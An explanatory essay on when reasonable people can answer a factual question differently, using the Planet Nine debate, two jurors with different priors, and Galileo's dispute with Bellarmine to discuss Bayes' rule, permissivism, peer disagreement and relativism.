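# When several answers to a factual question can all be reasonable

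## Facts, evidence and reasonable answers

Some factual questions have a single true answer, but the available evidence leaves room for careful people to answer them differently. Philosophers discuss such cases as rational disagreement. The central question is whether two people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence without either making an error in reasoning. This question also arises in practice, when juries have to reach verdicts on incomplete evidence and when companies that train language models have to decide how a model should answer if experts are split.

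One current example is the search for a planet far beyond Neptune. In 2014 Scott Sheppard and Chad Trujillo suggested that an unseen planet was pulling on a group of small icy bodies there. Konstantin Batygin and Michael Brown of Caltech took up the idea, and in 2016 they reported that six of these bodies have orbits that point the same way in space and tilt by a similar amount. They calculated that chance would produce both patterns about 0.007% of the time (Means, 2024, *What's up with Planet Nine?*). They proposed a planet of 5 to 10 Earth masses, some 400 to 800 astronomical units from the Sun (one unit, or au, is the average distance from the Earth to the Sun), and named it Planet Nine. As of 30 November 2026, nobody had found it (Cooper, 2026, *Astronomers uncover new evidence in the hunt for a missing planet beyond Neptune*).

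Astronomers who know the data well disagree about whether Planet Nine exists. David Nesvorny of the Southwest Research Institute told Means that he began as a sceptic and changed his mind when none of his own ideas could explain the orbits. Samantha Lawler of the University of Regina suspects that the pattern comes from where telescopes have happened to look. David Tholen of the University of Hawaii puts himself "in the gray area". Pedro Bernardinelli of the University of Washington says in Scientific American's *We May Be on the Brink of Finding the Real Planet Nine* that he is "fairly convinced that it's probably not there".

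"Does Planet Nine exist?" has one true answer, whatever astronomers think. Whether an answer is reasonable depends on the evidence astronomers have and how they use it, and more than one answer may be reasonable. Suppose the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, a new survey telescope in Chile, photographs the planet next year. Bernardinelli will have leaned the wrong way, but that wouldn't mean he reasoned badly from the orbits he knew about. Someone who believed in Planet Nine because of a horoscope would be right, but their belief would still have been unreasonable.

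### Evidence, belief and credence

The answer to a factual question depends on how the world is, not on what anyone values or prefers. A reasonable answer is one that someone could reach from the available evidence without a mistake in reasoning, whether or not it is true. An expert's endorsement isn't enough to make an answer reasonable, since experts make mistakes. Evidence is any available information that bears on the claim, such as observations, records and other people's reports. For Planet Nine, it includes the known orbits, the record of where each survey pointed its telescope, the computer simulations and the failure of every search so far.

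In the simplest description, a person can believe a claim, disbelieve it or suspend judgment. Nesvorny believes that the planet exists, while Tholen suspends judgment. Lawler is harder to place. She told Scientific American that nobody should bring in something more complicated while ordinary scatter could still account for the data, which sounds more like refusing to believe in the planet than believing that it is absent.

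Three categories are too few for many purposes, so philosophers and statisticians also use credences. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1, and a person's credences in a claim and in its denial should add up to 1. Roughly, someone with a credence of 0.8 would pay up to 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is true. There is no agreed way to convert credences into beliefs. On one common proposal, believing something means having a credence above some threshold, but people set the threshold in different places. Two astronomers who both have a credence of 0.7 that Planet Nine exists might therefore describe themselves as a believer and an agnostic, even though they are equally confident.

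### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule describes how a credence should change when new evidence comes in. Its most convenient form uses odds, which are the credence in a claim divided by the credence in its denial. A credence of 0.5 means even odds, and a credence of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In symbols, with H for the claim and E for the evidence:

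P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The odds form of Bayes' rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of H given E equals the probability of E given H, times the prior probability of H, divided by the overall probability of E. Dividing this equation by the same equation for not-H cancels the overall probability of E.

The prior odds are the odds someone gives the claim before taking a particular piece of evidence into account. They can reflect earlier evidence, because the posterior odds after one update become the prior odds for the next. Brown starts from the idea that a planet is an ordinary thing to find, because astronomers see planets of this sort on distant orbits around other stars. Lawler starts from the possibility that there is nothing to explain.

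The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of the claim, one below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged. People easily forget to consider how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false. Aligned orbits are what one would expect if a large planet's gravity were shaping them, but they support the planet's existence only to the extent that one would not expect them without it. Batygin and Brown's 0.007% is an estimate of how probable the pattern is if there is no planet, not of how probable it is that there is no planet.

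Most of the argument about Planet Nine concerns that estimate. The bodies are bright enough to see only near their closest approach to the Sun, bad winter weather obscures parts of the sky, and the crowded stars of the Milky Way hide faint moving objects. Scientific American compares this to shining a flashlight on one patch of a dark floor and finding a handful of marbles there, when marbles may lie all over the floor. If surveys would find a cluster whether or not the orbits really cluster, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the finding is weak evidence.

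Siraj, Chyba and Tremaine (2026), in *Measuring Apsidal Clustering*, found a way to remove much of this effect. A body's position and the size, shape and plane of its orbit leave only two possible orientations for the orbit, one with the body moving toward the Sun and one with it moving away. A survey that looks at that spot is about equally able to detect the body in either case, so the uneven coverage of the sky cancels, and any remaining preference for one direction should belong to the orbits themselves. With this method and a sample enlarged from 21 bodies to 25, the evidence for clustering weakened but did not disappear, falling from 2.7 sigma to 1.9 (sigma measures how far a pattern stands out from chance).

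A search that finds nothing is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio is below 1, because finding nothing is more probable if there is nothing to find. How much it lowers the odds depends on how good the search was. Even Rubin could miss a dark, bare rock, or a planet that lies in front of the Milky Way. Still, Batygin told The Debrief that the hypothesis is "readily refutable", and Rubin is now operating.

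Bayes' rule determines the posterior from a prior and a likelihood ratio, but it does not specify how to choose the first prior. Two people can therefore both apply the rule correctly, start from different priors and end with different credences.

### Uniqueness and permissivism

Philosophers disagree about whether two people who draw different conclusions from the same evidence can both be rational. Uniqueness is the thesis that a body of evidence permits at most one rational attitude to a claim, while permissivism holds that some bodies of evidence permit more than one.

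Jackson and LaFore, in *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*, stress an asymmetry between uniqueness and permissivism. Uniqueness covers every body of evidence, so a single exception would refute it. Permissivism is only the claim that at least one exception exists, wherever it may be. A permissivist can therefore consistently hold that the evidence for a round Earth allows only one answer. Unlike relativism about truth, permissivism does not make truth vary from person to person.

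Both theses come in a version for belief and a version for credence. The belief version of uniqueness allows at most one of belief, disbelief and suspension of judgment. The credence version allows at most one numerical degree of confidence. This is far more demanding, so a philosopher can reject it and still accept the belief version. For example, the evidence for a claim might permit any credence from 0.90 to 0.95 but require everyone in that range to believe it.

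Philosophers argue over whether evidence supports a claim by itself or only together with a person's standards for weighing it. They first need to find disagreements that test these two views, and many that seem to test them do not.

### Different evidence

Uniqueness concerns one body of evidence at a time. If two people have different evidence, both theses allow them to differ, so their disagreement is not evidence for either thesis.

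This explains part of the disagreement over Planet Nine. Tholen pointed out to Means that astronomers measure the clustering with different sets of bodies, and that the cutoff for including a body is arbitrary. Lawler's team used eight distant bodies from its own survey and saw no clustering. Brown and Batygin's 2021 analysis used 11 of the 25 bodies that Siraj and colleagues now count. An astronomer who stopped reading in 2021 might reason flawlessly from those 11 and be more confident that the planet exists than a colleague who knows about all 25. But her answer would no longer be reasonable given the evidence available in 2026.

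People who disagree cannot always pool their evidence to see whether the disagreement goes away, because much of what they know is hard to pass on, such as an observer's feel for which detections to trust. Jackson and LaFore credit the philosopher Roger White with the argument that even jurors who sit through the same trial may not share all their evidence.

### One question with two meanings

The astronomer Megan Schwamb wrote in Scientific American that "How many planets are in the solar system?" should be an easy question but isn't. One reason is that Planet Nine may exist. The other is that the answer depends on what counts as a planet.

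In 2005 Brown and two colleagues discovered Eris, a body about the size of Pluto and much farther away. Either Eris was also a planet or Pluto might not be one, so the International Astronomical Union (IAU) set out to define the term. Schilling reported at the time in *Planets and Dwarf Planets* that the draft the IAU published on 16 August 2006 would have counted Pluto, Eris, the asteroid Ceres and Pluto's moon Charon as planets, bringing the total to twelve. Eight days later the members adopted a different definition, under which a planet orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit (IAU, 2006). Pluto fails the last condition, which leaves eight planets. Members passed the definition by a large majority without counting the votes. A separate resolution, which made Pluto the prototype of a new class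 of objects, passed by 237 votes to 157.

The vote changed what counted as a planet, but it did not change Pluto or the object Brown had discovered. "As of today I have no longer discovered a planet," he said in *Pluto Demoted*, Space.com's story on the vote. The 157 members who voted no were not mistaken about Pluto's size or orbit.

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about the meaning of a word in it. His test is to ban the word and see whether the two sides can find a sentence, without using it, that they still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute. If they can, the dispute was about more than the word; otherwise it was verbal. Without the word "planet", both sides of the dispute about Pluto agree that it orbits the Sun, is round and shares its region of space with many other bodies. They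 can argue only about how astronomers should talk. By contrast, Chalmers points out in his lecture slides *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress* that people who agree on what "killed" means may still disagree about whether Oswald killed Kennedy.

Nesvorny and Bernardinelli would also still disagree about Planet Nine without the word "planet", because they would give different answers if asked whether a body of 5 to 10 Earth masses is orbiting the Sun several hundred au out. A dispute about the number of planets can therefore be partly verbal and partly factual, and the two parts need separate treatment.

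Even "Is there an undiscovered planet out there?" covers more than one question. Lykawka, Bernardinelli and Horner (2026), in *Signatures of an Earth-class Planet in the Distant Solar System*, simulated 4.5 billion years of the outer solar system's history and found that a planet of two Earth masses, at 350 to 500 au, would account for several puzzling groups of distant bodies. They add that recently discovered bodies appear not to fit the predictions for Planet Nine. Bernardinelli's doubts about Planet Nine are consistent with this result, because the two planets would have different masses and orbits. Anyone who answers the question, including a language model, therefore has to find out which planet the asker means.

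Chalmers offers his test as a rule of thumb, and it has exceptions. Daniel Cohnitz notes that some philosophers reject the idea of detecting a verbal dispute by drawing distinctions until the dispute stops. Verbal disputes can also have serious consequences, as when a court has to decide what counts as murder.

### Values presented as facts

Words such as "torture" express a judgment as well as a description. Two people may agree on everything an interrogator did to a prisoner and how it affected him, and still dispute whether it was torture. If they avoid the word, they may find that they disagree about whether the treatment was wrong.

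Disagreements of this kind need not be verbal. Chalmers imagines two moral philosophers, one of whom judges acts by duties and the other by consequences, who agree on every non-moral feature of an act and disagree about whether it was right. Once they have given up "right", "ought" and "good", they can no longer state their disagreement, but in his view they have only run out of words and the disagreement is as real as before. It is still not a disagreement about a factual question as defined above. (Some philosophers hold that there are moral facts. The definition takes no side on that. It only keeps such questions apart from ones like the existence of a planet.)

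The harder cases involve no moral vocabulary. Two engineers might agree that a bridge has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any given year, yet disagree about whether it is safe. They disagree about how much risk the public should bear, although they sound as if they disagree about the estimate. A useful check is to ask each of them what they expect to happen. If their forecasts match in every detail, they disagree about values or the meaning of their words.

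People can also disagree about the facts and agree about what to do. Bernardinelli thinks Planet Nine probably doesn't exist, but that it would be silly not to look for it. Matthew Holman of Harvard, who told Means that he isn't sure which way the evidence leans, considers the idea compelling enough to deserve research time. Neither man's support for the search shows how likely he thinks the planet is to exist.

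### The disagreements that remain

Some disagreement about Planet Nine remains after all this sorting. Two astronomers can use the same 25 orbits and the same simulations, mean the same planet, and set aside the question of telescope time, yet still differ over how probable such a planet was to begin with. Only a limited range of disagreement is reasonable, though. Before Rubin opened, Brown told Scientific American that astronomers *know* there is a distant body of about seven Earth masses. With the clustering down to 1.9 sigma, anyone that confident needs strong support from elsewhere, perhaps from his and Batygin's 2024 argument about bodies that cross Neptune's orbit.

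Jackson and LaFore give a tidier example. Palaeobiologists disagree about what the plates and spikes along Stegosaurus's back were for. Some think they regulated the animal's temperature, some that they were a defence, and some that they helped the animals recognise one another. They all have the same fossils and understand the question in the same way, and the question doesn't involve anyone's values. Jackson and LaFore see no reason to call any of them irrational. A defender of uniqueness would reply that the fossils support one attitude at most, quite possibly suspension of judgment, and that anyone who holds a different one has misjudged the fossils.

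## Two jurors with the same evidence

Suppose someone has stolen cash from an office safe. The thief must be one of the five people with a key, and one of them, the defendant, is in debt. Two jurors, Nora and Paul, know this much before they hear the main evidence. Nora doubts that debt makes much difference to who steals, so she treats the five keyholders alike, and her prior odds of guilt are 1 to 4. Paul thinks debt is a strong motive and starts at even odds.

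A witness then testifies that she saw the defendant leave the building late on the night of the theft. Nora and Paul agree that this testimony is ten times as probable if he is guilty as if he is innocent, so they share a likelihood ratio of 10. Nora's odds of guilt rise from 1/4 to 2.5, which is a credence of 2.5/3.5, or about 71%. Paul's rise from 1 to 10, which is a credence of 10/11, or about 91%. If both convict only at 90% or above, Paul votes guilty and Nora votes not guilty.

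Courts rarely put a number on "beyond reasonable doubt", and the right threshold depends on how much worse it is to jail an innocent person than to free a guilty one. Nora and Paul agree on that question of values. They differ only in their priors, since they have the same evidence and neither has made an arithmetic error.

Here is where they would end up with weaker or stronger testimony:

| Likelihood ratio | Nora (starts at 1 to 4) | Paul (starts at 1 to 1) |
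|---|---|---|
| 1 (no support either way) | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 71% | 91% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 99.9% |

Paul's odds are always four times Nora's, because both jurors multiply their odds by the same likelihood ratio. Strong enough evidence still brings their credences together, since no credence can go above 100%. Weak evidence can push them slightly apart, and a likelihood ratio of 2 widens the gap from 30 percentage points to 33. A credence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which Paul reaches with a likelihood ratio of 9 and Nora with a ratio of 36. Evidence between those strengths puts Paul above 90% and leaves Nora below it. With a ratio of 1,000, perhaps from clear footage of the defendant at the safe, both pass 99%.

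Two people who share strong evidence therefore can't reasonably differ much, provided that their priors aren't too far apart. A juror who started at a million to one against guilt would still be 99.9% sure of the defendant's innocence after watching the footage. That answer is reasonable only if the juror's prior was reasonable.

### Which priors are reasonable

According to Tokhadze's *Extreme Permissivism Revisited* (2022), subjective Bayesians ask only that a person's credences obey the laws of probability. The million-to-one juror meets that requirement. The philosopher Patrick Suppes imagined a shopper who also meets it. The shopper has bought grapes at one store fifteen times without getting rotten ones, but still gives a probability of 2/3 to rotten grapes this time. Suppes called this prior unreasonable but admitted he couldn't say which prior would be best. Titelbaum and Kopec, in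 *Plausible Permissivism*, think a Bayesian can accept that. One can rule out crazy priors, such as those that allow no learning from experience, and still be far from identifying a single correct one.

Sometimes records settle which starting credence is reasonable. Tokhadze describes a doctor whose patient has a rash that appears in 90% of people with a certain disease and 10% of people without it. Only 1 person in 1,000 has the disease. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the rash raises the odds of disease from 1:999 to 9:999, and the doctor's credence should still be below 1%. A doctor who knew how rare the disease was but started at even odds, on the ground that the patient either has it or doesn't, would plainly be mistaken.

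Paul would have made the same mistake if he had reached even odds that way. The reasoning would apply equally to each of the five keyholders, and five credences of 0.5 add up to 2.5. His actual reason is better, but he has no figures on how much more often people in debt steal from the office, and Nora has none to support her doubts. The facts about the keys and the debt rule out a prior close to 0 or 1 but allow a wide range in between. Scientists who argue about the origin of COVID-19 have the same difficulty choosing a starting point.

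Priors can also affect the likelihood ratio. To judge how probable the testimony is if the defendant is innocent, a juror has to consider what else he might have been doing in the building and who else might have taken the money. Tokhadze illustrates this with a coin that lands heads eight times in ten tosses. If the coin is fair, the probability of that result is about 4%. If it isn't, the probability depends on how strongly the coin is biased and in which direction, so calculating it requires a prior over the possible biases. Nora and Paul happen to agree on a likelihood ratio of 10, but two real jurors might not.

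### Can both jurors be rational?

Gideon Rosen thought it obvious that reasonable people can disagree when they have the same evidence. When a jury is split over a difficult case, he wrote in 2001, "the mere fact of disagreement does not mean that someone is being unreasonable". Smith (2023), in *Permissivism*, counts this appeal to intuition among the earliest motivations for permissivism, but she doesn't put much weight on it. She cites Nathan Ballantyne's suggestion that when people hear about thoughtful, competent jurors, they may be judging that the jurors are reasonable in general. It doesn't follow that each juror's belief about the defendant is reasonable.

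Some juries could be divided because jurors bring different evidence with them, but Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, doubts that this explains every such disagreement. Rosen also mentioned palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and nearly all their relevant evidence is in books and papers that any of them can read. Schoenfield adds that if stray facts from daily life counted as evidence about dinosaurs, it would no longer be clear that a palaeontologist has more of it than a philosopher who has shopped at more grocery stores in Ohio.

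Her own argument for permissivism concerns precision. If uniqueness holds for credences, a person's evidence fixes one exact number as the right credence that more than three hundred elephants exist. General principles of reasoning, such as preferring the best explanation, don't seem able to produce such a number. The belief version of uniqueness similarly implies that a person must see some exact number of black ravens, perhaps 28, before believing that all ravens are black.

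Defenders of uniqueness can soften their view by saying that the one rational response is sometimes a range, such as 0.4 to 0.6, although Smith notes that the theory of imprecise credences has its own difficulties. Or they can say that the evidence supports exactly 0.7 but that people who come close deserve some leeway, because nobody can arrive at that number precisely. Neither reply easily accounts for a gap as wide as 71% to 91%, so a defender of uniqueness will probably say that Nora, Paul, or both started from the wrong prior.

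### White's pills

Roger White's *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005) contains the best-known objection to permissivism. Imagine a juror who has no evidence about a defendant and has two pills in front of her. One will make her believe he is guilty, and the other will make her believe he is innocent. She takes one at random and comes to believe he is guilty. As long as she remembers the pill, she must admit that her belief is no more likely to be true than its opposite, so she can't sensibly keep it.

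Now suppose she hears a full trial, and the evidence permits either belief. She weighs it carefully and ends up with one of the two, though the evidence did not settle which. White asks what advantage weighing the evidence has over taking the pill for someone who wants to believe the truth. If it has none, permissivism allows a person to believe something while regarding the opposite as equally likely, which is incoherent.

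Schoenfield replies that people weigh evidence by epistemic standards, and that more than one set of standards can be rational. For a Bayesian, these standards are priors and conditional probabilities. Part of having a standard is expecting it to lead to the truth. A juror will therefore refuse a pill that might give her a belief her standards don't support. She will also refuse a pill that would replace her standards, because she doesn't expect the new standards to do as well.

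A simple scoring rule sets the penalty for a credence at the square of its distance from the truth, with guilt as 1 and innocence as 0. Using her own credence, Nora expects a penalty of 0.204 if she keeps it and 0.242 if she adopts Paul's. A pill that gave her one or the other at random would have an expected penalty of 0.223. Using his own credence, Paul expects a penalty of 0.083 if he keeps it and 0.121 if he adopts hers. Each has a reason to refuse the pill, but each calculates it with the credence that is in dispute.

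Schoenfield accepts the circularity. She argues that nobody can defend their most basic standards without using them, not even someone who thinks only one set of standards is rational. (Galileo's quarrel with Cardinal Bellarmine raises the question of whether this leads to relativism.) She concludes that people who learn they would have had a different religion if they had grown up elsewhere have no reason to lose confidence, provided their upbringing gave them one of several rational sets of standards. She concedes an apparent tension, since a person should refuse a pill that changes her standards but needn't worry on learning that her childhood had the same effect.

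Smith finds two weaknesses in the reply. First, following Christensen, she thinks it odd for Nora to call Paul's credence rational and still expect it to be less accurate than her own, as if Nora had some way of finding the truth other than responding rationally to the evidence. Second, she objects that people who must always rate their own standards highest can never question them. A record of past verdicts that turned out wrong would help jurors question their standards, but they seldom have one.

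In *When Rational Reasoners Reason Differently*, Titelbaum and Kopec imagine people who do have a track record. Ten people in a room share all their evidence, but each has a different method of reasoning. On every question, nine of them reach one answer and the tenth reaches the opposite, and the nine are always right. Nobody can predict who will be the odd one out, but over time everyone is equally often, so each person is right 90% of the time. Titelbaum and Kopec hold that everyone, including the odd one out, may rationally believe the answer their own method gives.

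If so, weighing the evidence is better than taking a random pill, because it leads to the truth 90% of the time instead of 50%. White had assumed that where two opposite answers are permitted, about half of the people will be wrong. Titelbaum and Kopec compare this to concluding that a jellybean drawn at random from a bin is equally likely to be red or green because the bin contains at least one of each.

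A defender of uniqueness can answer that the ten people don't have the same evidence, since each knows the result of her own reasoning but not of the others'. Titelbaum and Kopec find this absurd because it would mean that someone who misjudges the evidence gains new evidence that makes her mistaken belief rational. But the idea isn't so strange given the track record. A gauge that is right 90% of the time provides evidence even when it is wrong, and a method of reasoning might do the same. The example of the room shows that reliable methods can lead to opposite answers, but it is less clear that the example refutes uniqueness. No actual jury has a track record anything like the one in the example.

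### Belief and disbelief on the same evidence

Nora and Paul both think the defendant is probably guilty. Both can be reasonable under moderate permissivism, which allows a range of credences on the same evidence and so may allow one person to believe what another suspends judgment about. Extreme permissivism allows one person to believe a claim that another disbelieves. *Do Great Minds Really Think Alike?* (Willard-Kyle 2016) defends the extreme view by arguing that people can rationally differ in how they weigh a theory's virtues.

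Jackson (2026), in *The Case for Epistemic Options*, goes further and argues that a single juror can be free to believe, disbelieve or suspend judgment. In her example, an eyewitness places the defendant at the scene of a murder but has changed his story between interviews. The defendant's DNA is also at the scene, but a prior relationship could explain it, and another suspect has a plausible motive. The evidence as a whole fits either guilt or innocence.

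Jackson distinguishes this case from a tie. With a fair coin, the considerations for heads and tails match exactly, and everyone should suspend judgment. In the murder trial, the considerations are of different kinds and don't add up neatly, so she represents their combined force as a wide interval of probabilities on both sides of 0.5. She concludes that this evidence permits all three attitudes, because it doesn't point in any one direction and so doesn't require any one of them.

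The last step is the doubtful one, because suspending judgment looks like the right response to evidence that favours neither side. Jackson worries that this would lead to too much scepticism, since the evidence on most controversial subjects is mixed and it doesn't seem irrational to have opinions about them. Her worry has some force for historians and philosophers, but less for jurors, who can vote not guilty without believing that the defendant is innocent.

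Tokhadze uses the likelihood ratio to argue against extreme permissivism. Two equally informed people both suspend judgment about a suspect's guilt, then receive the same new evidence. Tokhadze takes extreme permissivism to imply that one of them could now rationally believe that the suspect is guilty and the other that he is innocent. But evidence can justify a new belief in guilt only if it makes guilt more probable, which requires a likelihood ratio above 1, while a new belief in innocence requires a ratio below 1. Tokhadze argues that whether the ratio is above or below 1 depends on the evidence, the claim and the background information that both people share, so they can't both be right about the ratio.

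This argument doesn't rule out moderate permissivism. Tokhadze imagines two detectives, Salome and Naomi, who start with credences of 25% and 40% in a suspect's guilt and then receive the same evidence against him. If the likelihood ratio is 6, Salome ends at 67% and Naomi at 80%. If belief requires a credence above 70%, Naomi will believe he is guilty and Salome will suspend judgment.

Tokhadze's argument also doesn't rule out some extreme disagreements. If Nora had started at odds of 1 to 100 that the keyholder was guilty, the testimony against him would have left her 91% sure of his innocence and Paul 91% sure of his guilt, even though they agreed on the likelihood ratio. The argument doesn't apply here because Nora wasn't suspending judgment to begin with. The problem with her answer is her prior, which is far too low for one of only five possible thieves. Tokhadze also allows that there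 is sometimes no fact about whether the ratio is above or below 1, and says that a rational person will then neither believe nor disbelieve the claim. Jackson's murder trial may be such a case, and Tokhadze's advice seems safer for a juror than Jackson's.

The two camps may just be arguing about the word "rational". Schoenfield, in *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?*, suggests that on some views the disagreement comes close to being merely verbal. Chalmers's test, which is to ban the word and see whether the two sides still disagree, gives a mixed result. Both camps can agree that Nora followed Bayes' rule, that her prior led to 71%, and that Paul's prior has something in its favor too. A defender of uniqueness will still say that the keys and the debt support one starting point better than any other, even if nobody can say which, and a permissivist like Titelbaum or Kopec will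 deny it.

### When the jurors compare notes

Nora and Paul have so far reasoned alone. In the jury room, each learns what the other thinks, which is new evidence.

David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) describes a case in which five friends at a restaurant agree to add a 20% tip and split the bill equally. One works out in her head that they owe $43 each. Another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen thinks the first should become much less confident of her answer and take $45 about as seriously as $43. If her friend had said $450, which is more than the whole bill, she could have stuck to her own figure.

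Adam Elga's equal weight view, from *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), explains both verdicts. When someone disagrees with you, your probability that you are right should equal the probability you would have assigned, before working through the question, to being right if such a disagreement arose. You would have expected an epistemic peer to be right as often as you. But if the peer announced an absurd figure, you would have expected the mistake to be theirs. Because the diner has to judge from this earlier point of view, she can't use her own sum as proof that her friend's is wrong.

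The ten people in Titelbaum and Kopec's room should respond in much the same way. One of them starts with odds of 9 to 1 that her answer is right, then asks one of the others at random and hears the opposite answer. If she is right, only one of the nine others disagrees with her, so the probability of hearing the opposite answer was 1/9. If she is wrong, all nine disagree, so the probability was 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/9, which lowers her odds to 1 to 1, and she should suspend judgment. She already knew that at least one person in the room disagreed with her, but learning that a randomly chosen person disagrees raises the probability that she is the odd one out from 10% to 50%.

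Smith thinks this defeats the reply to White, because two people with reliable methods cannot keep their opposite beliefs once they have compared them. That is too harsh, since each was entitled to a belief before the conversation and should suspend judgment afterward because the evidence has changed. But the reply protects opposite beliefs only until the two people compare them. Willard-Kyle accepts a similar limit, claiming only that people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, perhaps without knowing that they disagree.

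If Nora and Paul averaged their credences, they would both arrive at 81% and acquit. But the result depends on when they average. If they had averaged their priors before the witness spoke, they would have started at 35% and ended at 84%. If they instead took the geometric mean of their odds, they would end at 5 to 1, or 83%, whether they did it before or after the testimony.

It isn't obvious that they should meet in the middle. In the restaurant case, at least one person has made a mistake, and the friend's answer is evidence about who it was. Here, Nora knows that Paul's arithmetic is correct. She could have predicted his 91% from his prior and the likelihood ratio they share, so hearing the number tells her nothing new about the defendant. Learning why he started at even odds might tell her something. If Paul knows how often office thieves turn out to be in debt, she should use that information.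 If he only has a stronger hunch, she needs some reason to think his hunches about theft are accurate before she gives it weight.

Thomas Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), objects that the equal weight view can stop the original evidence from affecting what peers should believe. Suppose one peer assigns a claim a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, and the evidence supports 0.2. Splitting the difference moves both to 0.5, which treats them as having judged the evidence equally well. Kelly thinks a rational person has to consider the original evidence as well as the other's opinion, so the two peers need not settle on the same probability. The usual reply is that the peer who misjudged the evidence feels just as sure of having reasoned well. Kelly can accept this, since a person may fail to recognise what the evidence supports, but it makes his view hard for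 jurors to apply.

Kelly also asks why two people should change their minds if each has recognised from the start that the other's credence is reasonable. One answer comes from Titelbaum and Kopec's room, where a person should move to 0.5 without finding any fault in her earlier reasoning. Nora and Paul have no track record to go on, so Kelly's question is harder to dismiss in their case.

The game theorist Robert Aumann proved a theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that may seem to rule out the jurors' situation. If two people have the same prior, update it by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's credence in a claim, then their credences must be equal, even if they have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

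To prove this, suppose the two credences were 0.7 and 0.9, and let C be the set of possibilities left open by their common knowledge. C can be divided according to the information the first person might have received. Her credence would be 0.7 in every case, or else it wouldn't be common knowledge that it is 0.7. Her prior probability for the claim given C is a weighted average of these credences, so it must also be 0.7. By the same reasoning about the information the second person might have received, his prior probability for the claim given C must be 0.9. But they have the same prior, and it can't give the claim two different probabilities given C.

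Nora and Paul have different priors, so the argument yields 71% from her prior and 91% from his, with no contradiction. They can both be perfect Bayesians, know everything about each other's credences, and still disagree. But if only one prior is rational, Aumann's theorem implies that perfectly rational people must have the same credence in a claim whenever their credences in it are common knowledge. A permissivist can accept the theorem and deny that rational people must start from the same prior.

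## Galileo, Cardinal Bellarmine and relativism about facts

Nora and Paul had different priors, but they agreed about what counted as evidence. Some disputes are also about what counts as evidence. The example philosophers use most often is Galileo's dispute with Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, the leading theologian in Rome, over whether the Earth moves around the Sun.

In 1610 Galileo began to report his telescope observations, including moons around Jupiter and thousands of unknown stars. He also found that Venus goes through a full cycle of phases, as the Moon does, which meant that it circles the Sun. This was strong evidence against Ptolemy's ancient model, in which everything circles the Earth, but it didn't show that the Earth moves. A rival model by the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth, predicts the same phases.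 The phases therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1 between Tycho's model and Copernicus's, in which the Earth moves.

Vanrie and Van Dyck (2021), in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Galileo*, point out that Bellarmine did look through the telescope, contrary to a popular story, and that he also asked the astronomers at the Jesuit college in Rome for their opinion. He didn't dispute what Galileo had seen. In his *Letter on Galileo's Theories*, written in April 1615 to a friar who had defended Copernicus, he accepted the Earth's motion as a convenient assumption for calculations but objected to calling it real. The Church Fathers all took the Bible literally where it describes the Sun as moving, and the Council of Trent had forbidden readings that went against their consensus. If someone truly demonstrated that the Earth circles the Sun, Bellarmine wrote, the Church would have to say that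 it had misunderstood Scripture. But nobody had shown him such a demonstration, and in a case of doubt "one may not depart from the Scriptures" as the Fathers explained them.

Galileo also believed that the Bible was the word of God and could not be false. He thought it imprudent to fix the meaning of a passage about nature when observation and reasoning might later prove the opposite. He had no proof yet that the Earth moves, but he was confident that one would come. In March 1616 the Church suspended Copernicus's book until it was corrected.

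### Is there a neutral standard?

Richard Rorty, in *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), asked what makes Scripture a bad source of evidence about the heavens. He argued that people separate science from religion because Galileo won, so the likely modern answer, that the two are separate matters, can't show that Galileo deserved to win. In Rorty's view, Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine each had his own "grid" for deciding what could count as evidence about the planets, and Rorty saw no neutral standard by which Bellarmine was irrational.

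Paul Boghossian turned Rorty's remarks into an explicit argument in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006) so that he could refute it. He starts from the basic rules by which people form beliefs. According to the rule he calls Observation, if something looks to be so in suitable conditions, you are justified in believing it unless you have stronger evidence against it. Bellarmine also relies on Revelation, which gives the same standing to what the Bible reveals. A set of such rules is an epistemic system. The review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out the argument in five steps, which amount to this:

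1. If some facts about what justifies what are absolute, people must be able to form justified beliefs about them.
2. People can't form justified beliefs about them.
3. So there are no absolute facts about justification.
4. If there are none, relativism about justification is true.
5. So relativism about justification is true.

Step 2 is the controversial one. Galileo can defend trusting his eyes only by using his eyes, and Bellarmine can defend Revelation only by citing the Bible. Each system is correct by its own standards, so neither man can prove that his is better without assuming that it is.

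Boghossian defines relativism about justification as step 3 plus two more claims. The first is that people who call a belief justified can speak truly only if they mean that it is justified according to the system they accept. The second is that no system is more correct than any other.

### Boghossian's rebuttal

Boghossian's main objection is that relativists can't coherently accept any epistemic system. Suppose that no belief is justified absolutely, so "Galileo's observations justify believing that the Earth moves" is untrue as it stands. The rules in an epistemic system are statements of the same kind, only more general. Observation, for example, is a rule about when a belief is justified, with no "according to this system" attached. If the particular judgments are untrue, the rules must be untrue too, and it is hard to see why anyone should care what follows from them.

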